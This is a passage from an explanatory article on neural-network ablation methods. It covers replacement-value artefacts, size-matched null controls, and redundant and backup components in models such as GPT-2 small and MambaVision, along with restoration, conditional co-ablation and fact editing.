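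Li and Janson compared ablation methods on 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using a task where the model chooses between names such as Mary and John. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. The rest of the loss under those methods must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant removes just as much information. If the same proportions held for changes of answer, most of the wrong answers after a zero ablation would be caused by the inserted zero.

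Even the optimal value can still affect predictions, because any value may push later layers toward some answer. The best value also depends on the inputs used to find it. If 90% of the pictures in the invented example were leopards, the best constant would probably be close to 9, and removing the neuron would cause hardly any errors on leopards.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed replacing a neuron's output with its peak value, the value it takes most often. They noticed that most attention neurons have outputs centred near zero, but some have two common nonzero values. The average output of such a neuron may be a value it almost never takes. They replaced the outputs of a random half of the attention neurons in several transformers and measured accuracy. The table shows the results, in percent, for two language models,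 Mistral 7B and RoBERTa, and an image classifier, ViT.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.05 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| Peak | 51.30 | 52.55 | 47.72 |
| Mean | 49.71 | 51.10 | 48.65 |
| Zero | 48.03 | 48.69 | 48.65 |
| Resample | 17.93 to 27.01 | 16.10 to 24.83 | 39.29 |

The three constants gave similar results, as we would expect for neurons centred near zero, and the differences in ViT were not statistically significant. Resampling did the most harm, but its values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, so they may be less typical than values from ordinary inputs. No constant was always best. With 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons replaced, accuracy was 11.20% with zero and 6.37% with the peak value.

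Even values taken from ordinary inputs can form an unnatural combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which a model's natural activations are points inside a circle. For example, the points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both lie inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, but copying the second coordinate of the second point into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside. Some of these departures from natural activations are harmless, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) built test cases with known answers to find out which detectors can identify the harmful ones.

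The kind of damage also affects how repeatable the errors are. Yang and colleagues damaged different sets of units within a layer to imitate 81 patients with aphasia. The share of patients they could match varied by 5.3% of its average when they added noise to the weights, and by 23.6% when they set the weights to zero. The pattern of errors from a single zero ablation may therefore depend heavily on which units were sampled.

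### Blacked-out pictures and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found a clear case of replacement values steering a model's predictions. They blacked out small squares of photographs, which removes part of the input rather than a component of the model. Researchers often do this to find which regions of a picture a classifier's answer depends on.

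Researchers tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more squares in the photographs, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labelled a flatworm with scattered black squares as a crossword puzzle. That label makes some sense for a grid of black squares, but it doesn't show which parts of the flatworm the classifier had been using.

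Jain and colleagues also measured how closely each new answer was related to the original one, using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new answers were mostly unrelated to the old ones. They compared this with a vision transformer, which processes a picture as separate patches, so they could leave some patches out instead of painting them black. Its answers changed less often, and the new ones were usually still related to the originals.

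Both networks lost about the same amount of picture content, so the difference in what they predicted instead came largely from the method of removal and the design of the network. Other fill colours produced similar results in ResNet-50. Retraining it on pictures with half their squares blacked out greatly reduced the problem, but the retrained network is no longer the one the researcher set out to study. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes adjusting the model's output instead, which requires access to the model's scores.

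Another test by Jain and colleagues shows why a random comparison is necessary. When they blacked out the squares that an explanation tool had ranked as most important to ResNet-50's answer, the answer often changed, but it changed about as often when they blacked out random squares.

If pictures from many unrelated classes all receive the same wrong label after an ablation, the replacement value may be producing that label. Repeating the ablation with a different replacement value is a quick check, because the label should change if the value was producing it.

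### A disturbance of the same size

Kousar and Zia used size-matched nulls to find out what the damage from removing a block measures. They studied MambaVision, an image classifier with two kinds of block. Attention blocks let each part of a picture use information from all the others, while Mamba blocks process the parts in order and carry a running summary forward. The smallest of the three models they tested, MambaVision-T, has six of each. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

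For the real ablation, they replaced a block's output with its average over 256 images. This changes each number in the output by some amount. For the first null, they applied the same changes in shuffled order, and for the second they kept the order but flipped the signs of a random selection. If the real ablation changes four numbers by 3, −1, 0 and 2, a shuffled null might change them by 0, 2, 3 and −1, and a sign-flipped null by −3, −1, 0 and 2. All three disturbances have the same overall size and enter at the same place, but the nulls no longer match what the block computed. The comparison gives the content effect:

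*content effect = accuracy after the null − accuracy after the real ablation*

A positive value means that the real ablation did more harm than a disturbance of equal size.

Removing single blocks from MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled nulls lowered it by almost the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. That interval lies within ±0.10 points, the range that Kousar and Zia had decided, after a pilot run but before the main experiment, to treat as equivalent to zero. Sign-flipped nulls led to the same conclusion.

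Removing the attention block L2B4 lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than removing any other block did. But the shuffled null at the same place lowered it by 1.29 points, so the drop doesn't show that L2B4's computation matters more than any other block's. Some places in the network are more fragile than others. Disturbances of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention block and by 0.08 at one Mamba block. The Mamba blocks always come before the attention blocks within a stage of the network, so this difference could be due to depth instead of block type.

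### Checking that the test can find something

Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two attention-only classifiers to check that it could detect a difference between a real ablation and its null. Removing a single block did up to 4.2 points more damage than the null in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. The interval for MambaVision-T is not directly comparable with these maximums because it describes an average, in which positive and negative effects partly cancel. The largest single-block effect in MambaVision-T was 0.19 points. The averages for DeiT-Small and Swin-T were only −0.11 and +0.07, so averages alone would hardly have distinguished the three models.

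MambaVision's small content effects also reflect how little each block matters. Removing one block caused an average loss of 0.34 points in MambaVision-T, compared with 2.1 in DeiT-Small and 1.7 in Swin-T. To adjust for this, Kousar and Zia divided the typical content effect by the typical damage from removal. The ratio was 0.20 for MambaVision-T and 0.42 and 0.25 for its two larger relatives, close to Swin-T's 0.24 and far below DeiT-Small's 0.91. It would therefore be wrong to call the content of MambaVision's blocks unusually unimportant.

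The nulls also have weaknesses. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, performance dropped 10.1 points under the shuffled null but only 1.4 under the real ablation, perhaps because shuffling can apply a large change to a number that normally stays small. Sign flipping avoids this but leaves about half of the changes as they were, so it is a weaker control. Results from a single shuffle can also be unreliable. For the first block of Swin-T, one shuffle suggested a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten was 0.32.

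Resample ablation uses values from real pictures, but it typically changes a part's output more than mean ablation does, so it is not a size-matched null. The difference between two random outputs is typically about 1.4 times the difference between one output and the average. In MambaVision-T, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none.

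The measured content effect also depends on the test pictures. For the first Mamba block, it was 0.08 points on clean pictures, too small to distinguish from zero, and 4.1 points on pictures with added noise. On larger pictures, Kousar and Zia found an average content effect of 0.23 points when they recalculated the replacement values for the new size, and none when they reused the old ones. A poorly matched replacement average disturbs the network more in both the real ablation and the null, which can hide the difference between them.

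Removing the attention block L3B3 lowered accuracy more than the null did, but the null lowered the probability of the right class more. The right class's rank changed by about the same small amount in both cases, so the difference in probability mostly reflected confidence. The intact MambaVision-T is underconfident because its training rewards cautious predictions. It gives its top answer an average probability of 61% but is right 82% of the time. An intervention that sharpens all the scores can therefore raise the probability of the right class even as it causes new errors.

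Kousar and Zia did not report which wrong classes the ablated models chose. It would be easy to record the new answer after each real ablation and each null, which would give both near-miss shares in the formula above from the same images.

### Removing all blocks of one type

Content mattered much more when Kousar and Zia removed several blocks together. MambaVision-T lost 3.9 points of accuracy without its six Mamba blocks and 20.6 points without its six attention blocks. These losses were 3.7 and 7.0 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Across the three model sizes, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

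Larger disturbances might do disproportionate damage regardless of their content, so the group removal also needs a null. Shuffling each block's changes separately may make the combined disturbance too small, because the real changes in different blocks may point in similar directions and add up. Two disturbances of length 1 have a combined length of 2 if they point the same way, but only about 1.4 if they are at right angles. Kousar and Zia therefore also used one shared shuffle for all the blocks in a stage, which preserves how the disturbances line up. These nulls did 1.4 to 2.5 times the damage of the single nulls added together, well below the figures for the real removals. For the attention blocks of MambaVision-T, the real removal did 12.8 points more damage than the shared null.

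Most of the extra damage from removing two blocks together came from the disturbance. Removing both blocks together did significantly more damage than removing them separately in nine of the 66 pairs, and all nine consisted of two blocks of the same type. Kousar and Zia tested the four strongest pairs against nulls with a shared shuffle, and only one did clearly more damage than its null. Extra damage from removing two blocks together is therefore not enough to show that they share a task.

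They also tested the mechanism by which the Mamba blocks adjust their processing to an image's content. Freezing this adjustment in a single block lowered performance by at most 0.23 points. Freezing only its dependence on the image in all the Mamba blocks at once removed 20% to 32% of what those blocks contribute, depending on the model's size. To check that freezing could reveal such a mechanism, they tried it on a small Mamba language model that had to copy random sequences. The model normally predicted 19% of the repeated tokens correctly, but it predicted none with the adjustment frozen.

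### Random features that are equally active

When the removed component is a set of learned features, the obvious control is to remove the same number of random ones. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) did this for 140 channels that respond to visual illusions in an image-denoising model. Removing them reduced a later layer's response to the illusions by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for 500 random sets of 140 channels. Only about four of the random sets reduced the response as much as the chosen channels did. But the random sets were not matched to the chosen channels for activity, and removing a channel that is nearly always inactive changes very little.

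In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers that receive a signal for each patch's position in the picture. In their main model, they found that 20 of 3,840 features respond mainly to particular rows or columns. Across the models they tested, such features were active on 14% to 31% of patches, while the typical feature was active on less than 0.5%. Because of this difference, they also used a second kind of control, random features matched to the position features in how often and how strongly they respond.

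| What Mannes and colleagues did to the main model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Rebuilt its activations from the features, removing none | 79.3% |
| Also removed 20 random features | 78.9% |
| Also removed 20 matched random features | 73.9% |
| Also removed the 20 position features | 50.3% |

Removing the ordinary random features lowers the score by 0.4 points beyond the rebuilding step, and removing the matched ones lowers it by 5.4. Removing the position features lowers it by 29.0, so most of their effect remains after the stricter comparison, but about a fifth of it comes just from losing active features. The second row is also a useful control, because the learned features reproduce the activations imperfectly and this alone lowers the score by 1.9 points.

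Researchers can match the size of the disturbance exactly when they intervene on directions in a model's activations. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) compared each real intervention with 32 random directions of identical length, and with one that carried information about a different operation. It also repeated the procedure four times without changing anything, to catch errors in the code. If the real intervention were no different from the random ones, it would have the largest effect of the 33 only about 3% of the time.

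Mannes and colleagues also swapped the position features between patches instead of removing them, so every value was one the model produces naturally. When a patch received the features of the patch at the same position in another picture, the encoded position stayed correct, and accuracy in the main model fell by only 0.3 points. When it received those of a different patch in the same picture, accuracy fell to 56.0%, 24.8 points lower than with the first swap. The two swaps differ in whether the position is correct, so the difference in accuracy is strong evidence that the model uses the position these features encode.

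In one example, the second swap changed the model's prediction from "coffee pot" to "water jug" without changing the image. In another, it changed the prediction from "chiton", a kind of mollusc, to "velvet". The first wrong answer looks close to the original and the second does not, but Mannes and colleagues didn't sort the wrong answers by type. To learn whether "water jug" had anything to do with lost position, we would need to know whether it was already the model's second choice and whether it also appears when matched random features are removed.

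## How can an ablation miss a cause, and which further tests find it?

The comparisons in the previous section keep us from blaming a component's loss for damage that the method caused. We can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a component does nothing because removing it changed nothing. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces this mistake to the definition of a cause that most ablation studies assume, in which an event depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. This definition goes back to David Hume, and the philosopher David Lewis formalised it in 1973.

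Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one rock had hit it, so by this definition the breaking depends on neither rock. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where two causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's never touches the bottle, though it would have broken it if Suzy had missed. This is preemption, in which a second cause acts only if the first fails.

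### Two components, four combinations

A component is necessary for an answer if the model stops giving that answer when we ablate only that component. A set of components is sufficient if the model still gives the answer when we ablate everything else. Suppose a model answers correctly when two components, A and B, together supply at least 1 point of support. The table shows three such models.

| Components left | Both are needed | Either is enough | B is a backup |
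|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, right | 1 + 1 = 2, right | 1 + 0 = 1, right |
| Only A | 0.5, wrong | 1, right | 1, right |
| Only B | 0.5, wrong | 1, right | 1, right |
| Neither | 0, wrong | 0, wrong | 0, wrong |

The "either is enough" model is an example of overdetermination, and the "B is a backup" model is an example of preemption. In both models, A and B are each sufficient, but neither is necessary.

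Ablating one component means comparing the top row with one of the two middle rows. This reveals both components when both are needed, but the answer doesn't change in the other two models. Looking at the scores helps under overdetermination, where the support falls from 2 to 1, but not with a backup, where it stays at 1. Mueller points out that scores can also fail under overdetermination if a later component responds barely more to A and B together than to one of them alone.

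Mueller considers preemption the easier case, because a researcher who knows about A can remove it and see what matters next. But the researcher has to find A first, and in the table, removing A has no effect. Measuring direct effects can help, because McGrath and colleagues found that they are often larger than total effects. With overdetermination, it is harder to know where to look. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of two simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. The effects of components that support the same answer usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

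Redundancy also makes descriptions of a model unstable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines methods that prune a model to the few connections a task requires. If two connections are interchangeable, small differences in the test inputs can decide which one these methods keep, so they can return different circuits for the same computation.

### Causes that affect only an intermediate step

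Ablation can miss a cause even when nothing is redundant. In an example that Mueller borrows from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can affect a later component that matters to the answer, even though removing the first component leaves the answer unchanged.

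Mueller found components of this kind in Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. Earlier research had identified a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but not how the model computes it. Mueller therefore measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the answer, and found features for particular numbers in the first layer, lists of numbers in the second, and increasing sequences in the third. Mueller also found features for the numbers in citations, which may reflect the test texts more than the task.

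### Contributing, being needed and being the only one

Reports of ablations often merge three claims about a component:

- It contributed to the answer in the intact model.
- The model needs it to give the answer.
- Nothing else in the model could do its job.

In the model with a backup, A contributed to the answer, but the model didn't need it. A model can also need a component even though another could replace it if a third were removed. Suppose A adds 2 points to the right answer, B adds 0.5 and C subtracts 1, and the model answers correctly if the total is above zero. Without A, the total is −0.5, so the model needs A. Without A and C, the total is 0.5, so B alone is enough.

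In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found this kind of opposition in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on sentences about people like Mary and John, and replaced attention heads' outputs with those from sentences containing three unrelated names. Replacing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 points, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 points to the lead when the circuit is working, but reduce it by about 1.1 once the circuit is gone.

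A model can depend on components that carry no information about the question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), the small language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. But giving the chosen neurons their values from other questions also changed almost nothing. Their activations are nearly constant across questions, so the model seems to depend on their usual values rather than on anything they compute about a particular question.

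*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. Sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much singing depends on it.

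### Restoring a component in a damaged run

Restoration is the reverse of ablation. The researcher runs the model on an altered input that no longer supports the right answer, puts back one component's output from the normal run, and measures how far the right answer recovers. In the table above, this starts from the bottom row. Restoring A alone brings back the right answer if either component is enough, but not if both are needed.

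Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied both tests to every attention head in GPT-2 small. The two results are related as follows:

*effect of removal = effect of restoration + interaction*

The interaction measures how much a head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is working normally. For L9H9, one of the three name movers, restoration raised the right name's lead by 2.575 points, but removal lowered it by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore −2.281. Removal alone would rank this head 12th, although it has the largest restoration effect.

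Restoration misses different heads than removal does. Nine heads help detect that a name has appeared before. All nine were among the 26 most important heads when ranked by removal, but only one was when ranked by restoration, because restoring one step has little effect while the steps that depend on it are still damaged.

Removal and restoration can both miss a silent backup. Restoration copies a component's output from the normal run, so if the backup contributed nothing in that run, the copy contributes nothing either. The backup L10H2 is nearly silent in this sense. Restoring it raised the lead by only about 0.12 points, and removing it lowered the lead by 0.05. But removing it after the name movers had been removed lowered the lead by 0.31.

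Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they look like parallel contributors. But Gong and colleagues, who measured direct contributions and replaced outputs with zeros, found that the eight backups together contribute much more after the name movers are removed. The difference in methods may explain the disagreement, or the increase may come mainly from the other backups.

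*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines removal and restoration to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. It classifies a connection as one of several that are all needed if only removal detects it, as one of several alternatives if only restoration detects it, and as one whose effect adds to the effects of the others if both detect it.

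One check was to remove one or two connections leading to the same component. Where the connections were alternatives, removing one had little effect on the output. Where all of them were needed, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. Where their effects added up, removing two did clearly more damage. Alternatives almost always came from heads with the same function. The classification works only if both tests keep about the same number of connections. If the removal test kept many more, some additive connections would appear to be detected only by that test.

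### Removing a known group first

Gong and colleagues designed a test for backups called conditional co-ablation. It starts from a group of components that the researcher already knows about, such as the three name movers, and takes four steps for each candidate:

1. Remove the candidate from the intact model and record how every token's score changes.
2. Remove the known group and use the resulting scores as a new baseline.
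3. Remove the candidate as well and record how the scores change from that baseline.
4. Compare the sizes of the two changes:

*growth = size of the candidate's effect without the known group − size of its effect with the group in place*

The size of an effect is the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Lowering every token's score by 2 points has a size of zero, because it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Lowering only one token's score by 2 points has a size of 1 if that token had a probability of 50%. A backup should have positive growth, while a head that matters equally in both conditions has none.

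Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to recognise by measuring each component separately in the intact model. Their proof uses a small invented model:

*scores = everything else + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w*

Here *w* is a push towards the right answer, and *q* is 1 while the known group is in place and 0 after we remove it. The backup's activation, *b*, is normally 1 and becomes 0 when we ablate the backup. Another component, *n*, also has an activation of 1 but doesn't affect the scores.

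While *q* is 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 whatever the value of *b*, so ablating the backup or slightly changing its activation has no effect. The same is true of *n*. Any importance score based on activations, single ablations and small changes must therefore be the same for both. Once the known group is ablated, the expression equals *b*, and ablating the backup as well removes the whole push. Ablating *n* still has no effect.

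The interaction between two components is the damage from removing both, minus the damage from removing each alone. For three components, it is the joint damage minus the single effects and the interactions between pairs. A second proof shows that removing a known group changes a candidate's effect by exactly the sum of the candidate's interactions with every nonempty subset of that group. With three name movers in the group, there are seven such interactions.

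Suppose that any one of three heads is enough to produce an answer. Removing one or two of them does no damage, but removing all three lowers the score by 1 point. The three-way interaction is 1, but every pairwise interaction is zero, so testing pairs reveals nothing. If we know two of the heads and remove them first, removing the third lowers the score by the full point. Interactions can also cancel out, so a candidate may interact with the known group even if removing it does the same damage before and after the group is removed.

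### How well it finds the backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. In the table, ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking by | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Best standard importance score from the intact model | 0.665 |
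| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Growth after removing other, matched heads | about 0.40 |

The last row uses the 16 groups, out of 5,000 random groups of three heads, that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and how much they changed the output. Removing these groups did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the removal disturbs the model.

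The best standard importance score reaches 0.665, but other measurements of the intact model do much better. For example, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows the name movers' gives 0.93. This is possible because the proof applies to a perfectly dormant backup seen in isolation, and real backups leave some traces. The eight labels also favour the method, because the researchers who chose them had removed the name movers and looked at what each head then contributed. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list of five likely backups without removing anything. Growth identified these with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

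Even with a high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight heads with the most growth were known backups. The method also needs a good starting group. Starting with one name mover was enough to reach a ROC-AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered it to 0.74.

The heads it finds make the description of the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues kept only the circuit's heads active, removed the name movers, and compared the drop in the right name's lead with the drop in the full model. The two drops differed by 0.47 points when the circuit had no backups. Adding the eight heads with the most growth reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding the known backups reduced it only to 0.30 and adding random heads did not reduce it. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18, but only one of them was a known backup, so a circuit can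 reproduce the size of a response with the wrong heads.

No comparable list of backups exists for other tasks. Across 12 further tests with different starting groups and sentence forms, growth was only weakly related to how much each head repaired, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

### Keeping later components from reacting

To measure how much a single head repairs, Gong and colleagues froze it at its output from the intact run, as in their experiment with the backups:

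*repair = lead after the removal − lead after the removal with the head frozen*

This measures only how the head's contribution changes after the removal, so a head that contributes the same amount before and after shows no repair, even if it is important.

Freezing also doesn't show how a head helps. Freezing the eight heads with the most growth lowered the lead by 0.90 points, compared with 0.57 for the known backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by the best standard importance score lowered it by 1.36, though none of them was a known backup. Some may be heads like L10H7, which helps after the removal because it suppresses the right name less. Freezing such a head makes it keep suppressing the name as much as before.

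### Removing components together

A joint ablation can show whether two parts compensate for each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a movement briefly before making it. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant region in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced the region in both halves, the pattern did not return before the mouse had to move. Evidently, each half can keep the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown this.

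The name task in GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern. The table gives the drop in the correct name's lead from 2.57 points in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas the effects of random heads roughly add up. Even so, the right name keeps an average lead of 1.27 points, and the model still scores it higher in 71% of sentences, so most of the right answers don't depend on these heads.

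Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. Yavuz started from only 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets. The experiment followed up a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Answering the riddle takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar, so "Simba" is the result of the first step alone.

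Yavuz used three smaller models and up to 11 such questions per model. Yavuz set the neurons to the values they had when the model answered only the first step, instead of removing them. "Simba", or the equivalent answer in other questions, then scored higher than the right answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random neurons never had this effect. Changing the full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

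On 17 of the 28 questions, two groups of neurons with no overlap could each change the answer. If a study had reported only one group, readers might have thought it was the only place where the model represents the second step. Such alternatives were more common when the right answer had a small lead, though Yavuz noticed this only after looking at the data. The new answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because these models often gave the result of the first step even without intervention.

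A sufficiency test, which keeps a set of components and ablates everything else, can also mislead. *FlyHack* (2026) ran this test on ten models of a fly's visual system that detect the direction of motion, keeping the connections with the largest individual effects. When the other connections were set to zero, it typically took 320 of the 604 connections to reproduce the behaviour. When the others were instead replaced with their average for the same moving picture, it often took only four or five. But most of these small sets contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages still carried information about the picture, so replacing connections with them was not a true ablation.

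The next table lists what each test can establish and how many runs it needs. A run is one pass of the model over all the test inputs.

| Test | Claim it supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | The component contributed in the intact model | One run for all components |
| Single ablation | The otherwise intact model needs it | One run per component |
| Restoration | It is enough to bring back part of the answer | One run per component |
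| Conditional co-ablation | It matters more once a known group is gone | Two runs per candidate, plus a known group |
| Freezing | Its reaction makes up for part of a loss | One run per component or group |
| Joint ablation of every combination | Which members of a group the model needs, and which can replace each other | 2ⁿ runs for *n* components |

### Interventions that open an unused route

These tests can miss causes, but an intervention can also create an effect that the intact model doesn't have. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this happens when researchers replace only part of a component's output.

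Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and later components respond only to the second, which could push the model towards "Paris". The output is (1, 0) on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and (−1, 0) on "The Colosseum is in". Only the first number differs between the sentences, so copying the layer's whole output from the Eiffel Tower sentence to the Colosseum sentence leaves the answer as "Rome".

Now suppose we copy only the part of the output along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The two sentences differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, and the model may answer "Paris". That answer would come from a route that neither sentence uses, so it wouldn't show that the diagonal direction stores the location. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* points out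 that directions like the second number are dormant because they don't vary across inputs, so any movement along them takes the model outside its normal range.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. It seemed to encode the positions of the names in a sentence, although it was in a feed-forward layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. Copying the layer's whole output is a useful check, because a direction that has a much larger effect than the whole output needs an explanation.

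Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a general one. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the example, copying along the other diagonal, (1, −1), gives (0, −1), which pushes away from "Paris" by the same amount. The two effects cancel, as they must if copying the whole output does nothing. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has an opposing effect.

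Methods that learn which part to copy tend to find these directions. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, copying one learned direction moved its answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by training the direction to match the effect of replacing the review, instead of rewarding larger effects.

Researchers dispute whether the routes are really dormant. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Wu and colleagues rejected that interpretation in 2024. The layer might instead contain two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel each other out, a possibility that Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely. Both interpretations fit the arithmetic in the example, so an effect larger than the whole is a warning sign but isn't enough to tell which one is correct.

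### Finding a fact and changing it

The same problem affects attempts to edit what a model knows. Researchers have used restoration to find the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact, then changed the weights in those layers so that the model gives a different answer. But Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of edit can also work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

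Makelov and colleagues explain this by showing that copying a single direction has nearly the same effect as a simple weight edit. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 points after "The Eiffel Tower is in", and one layer contributes nothing to either. If we edit that layer to add 5 points to "Rome" whenever the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, the model will answer "Rome". The edit works because the added 5 points exceed the 4-point lead, regardless of where the model stores the fact.

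Mueller suggests that the mismatch may also arise because a search that tests one component at a time missed some of the components that contribute to the answer. If two layers each hold enough information to produce "Paris", removing it from one will not change the answer. We would have to find both layers to delete the fact, but we could override it with only one layer that has enough influence to change the answer to "Rome".
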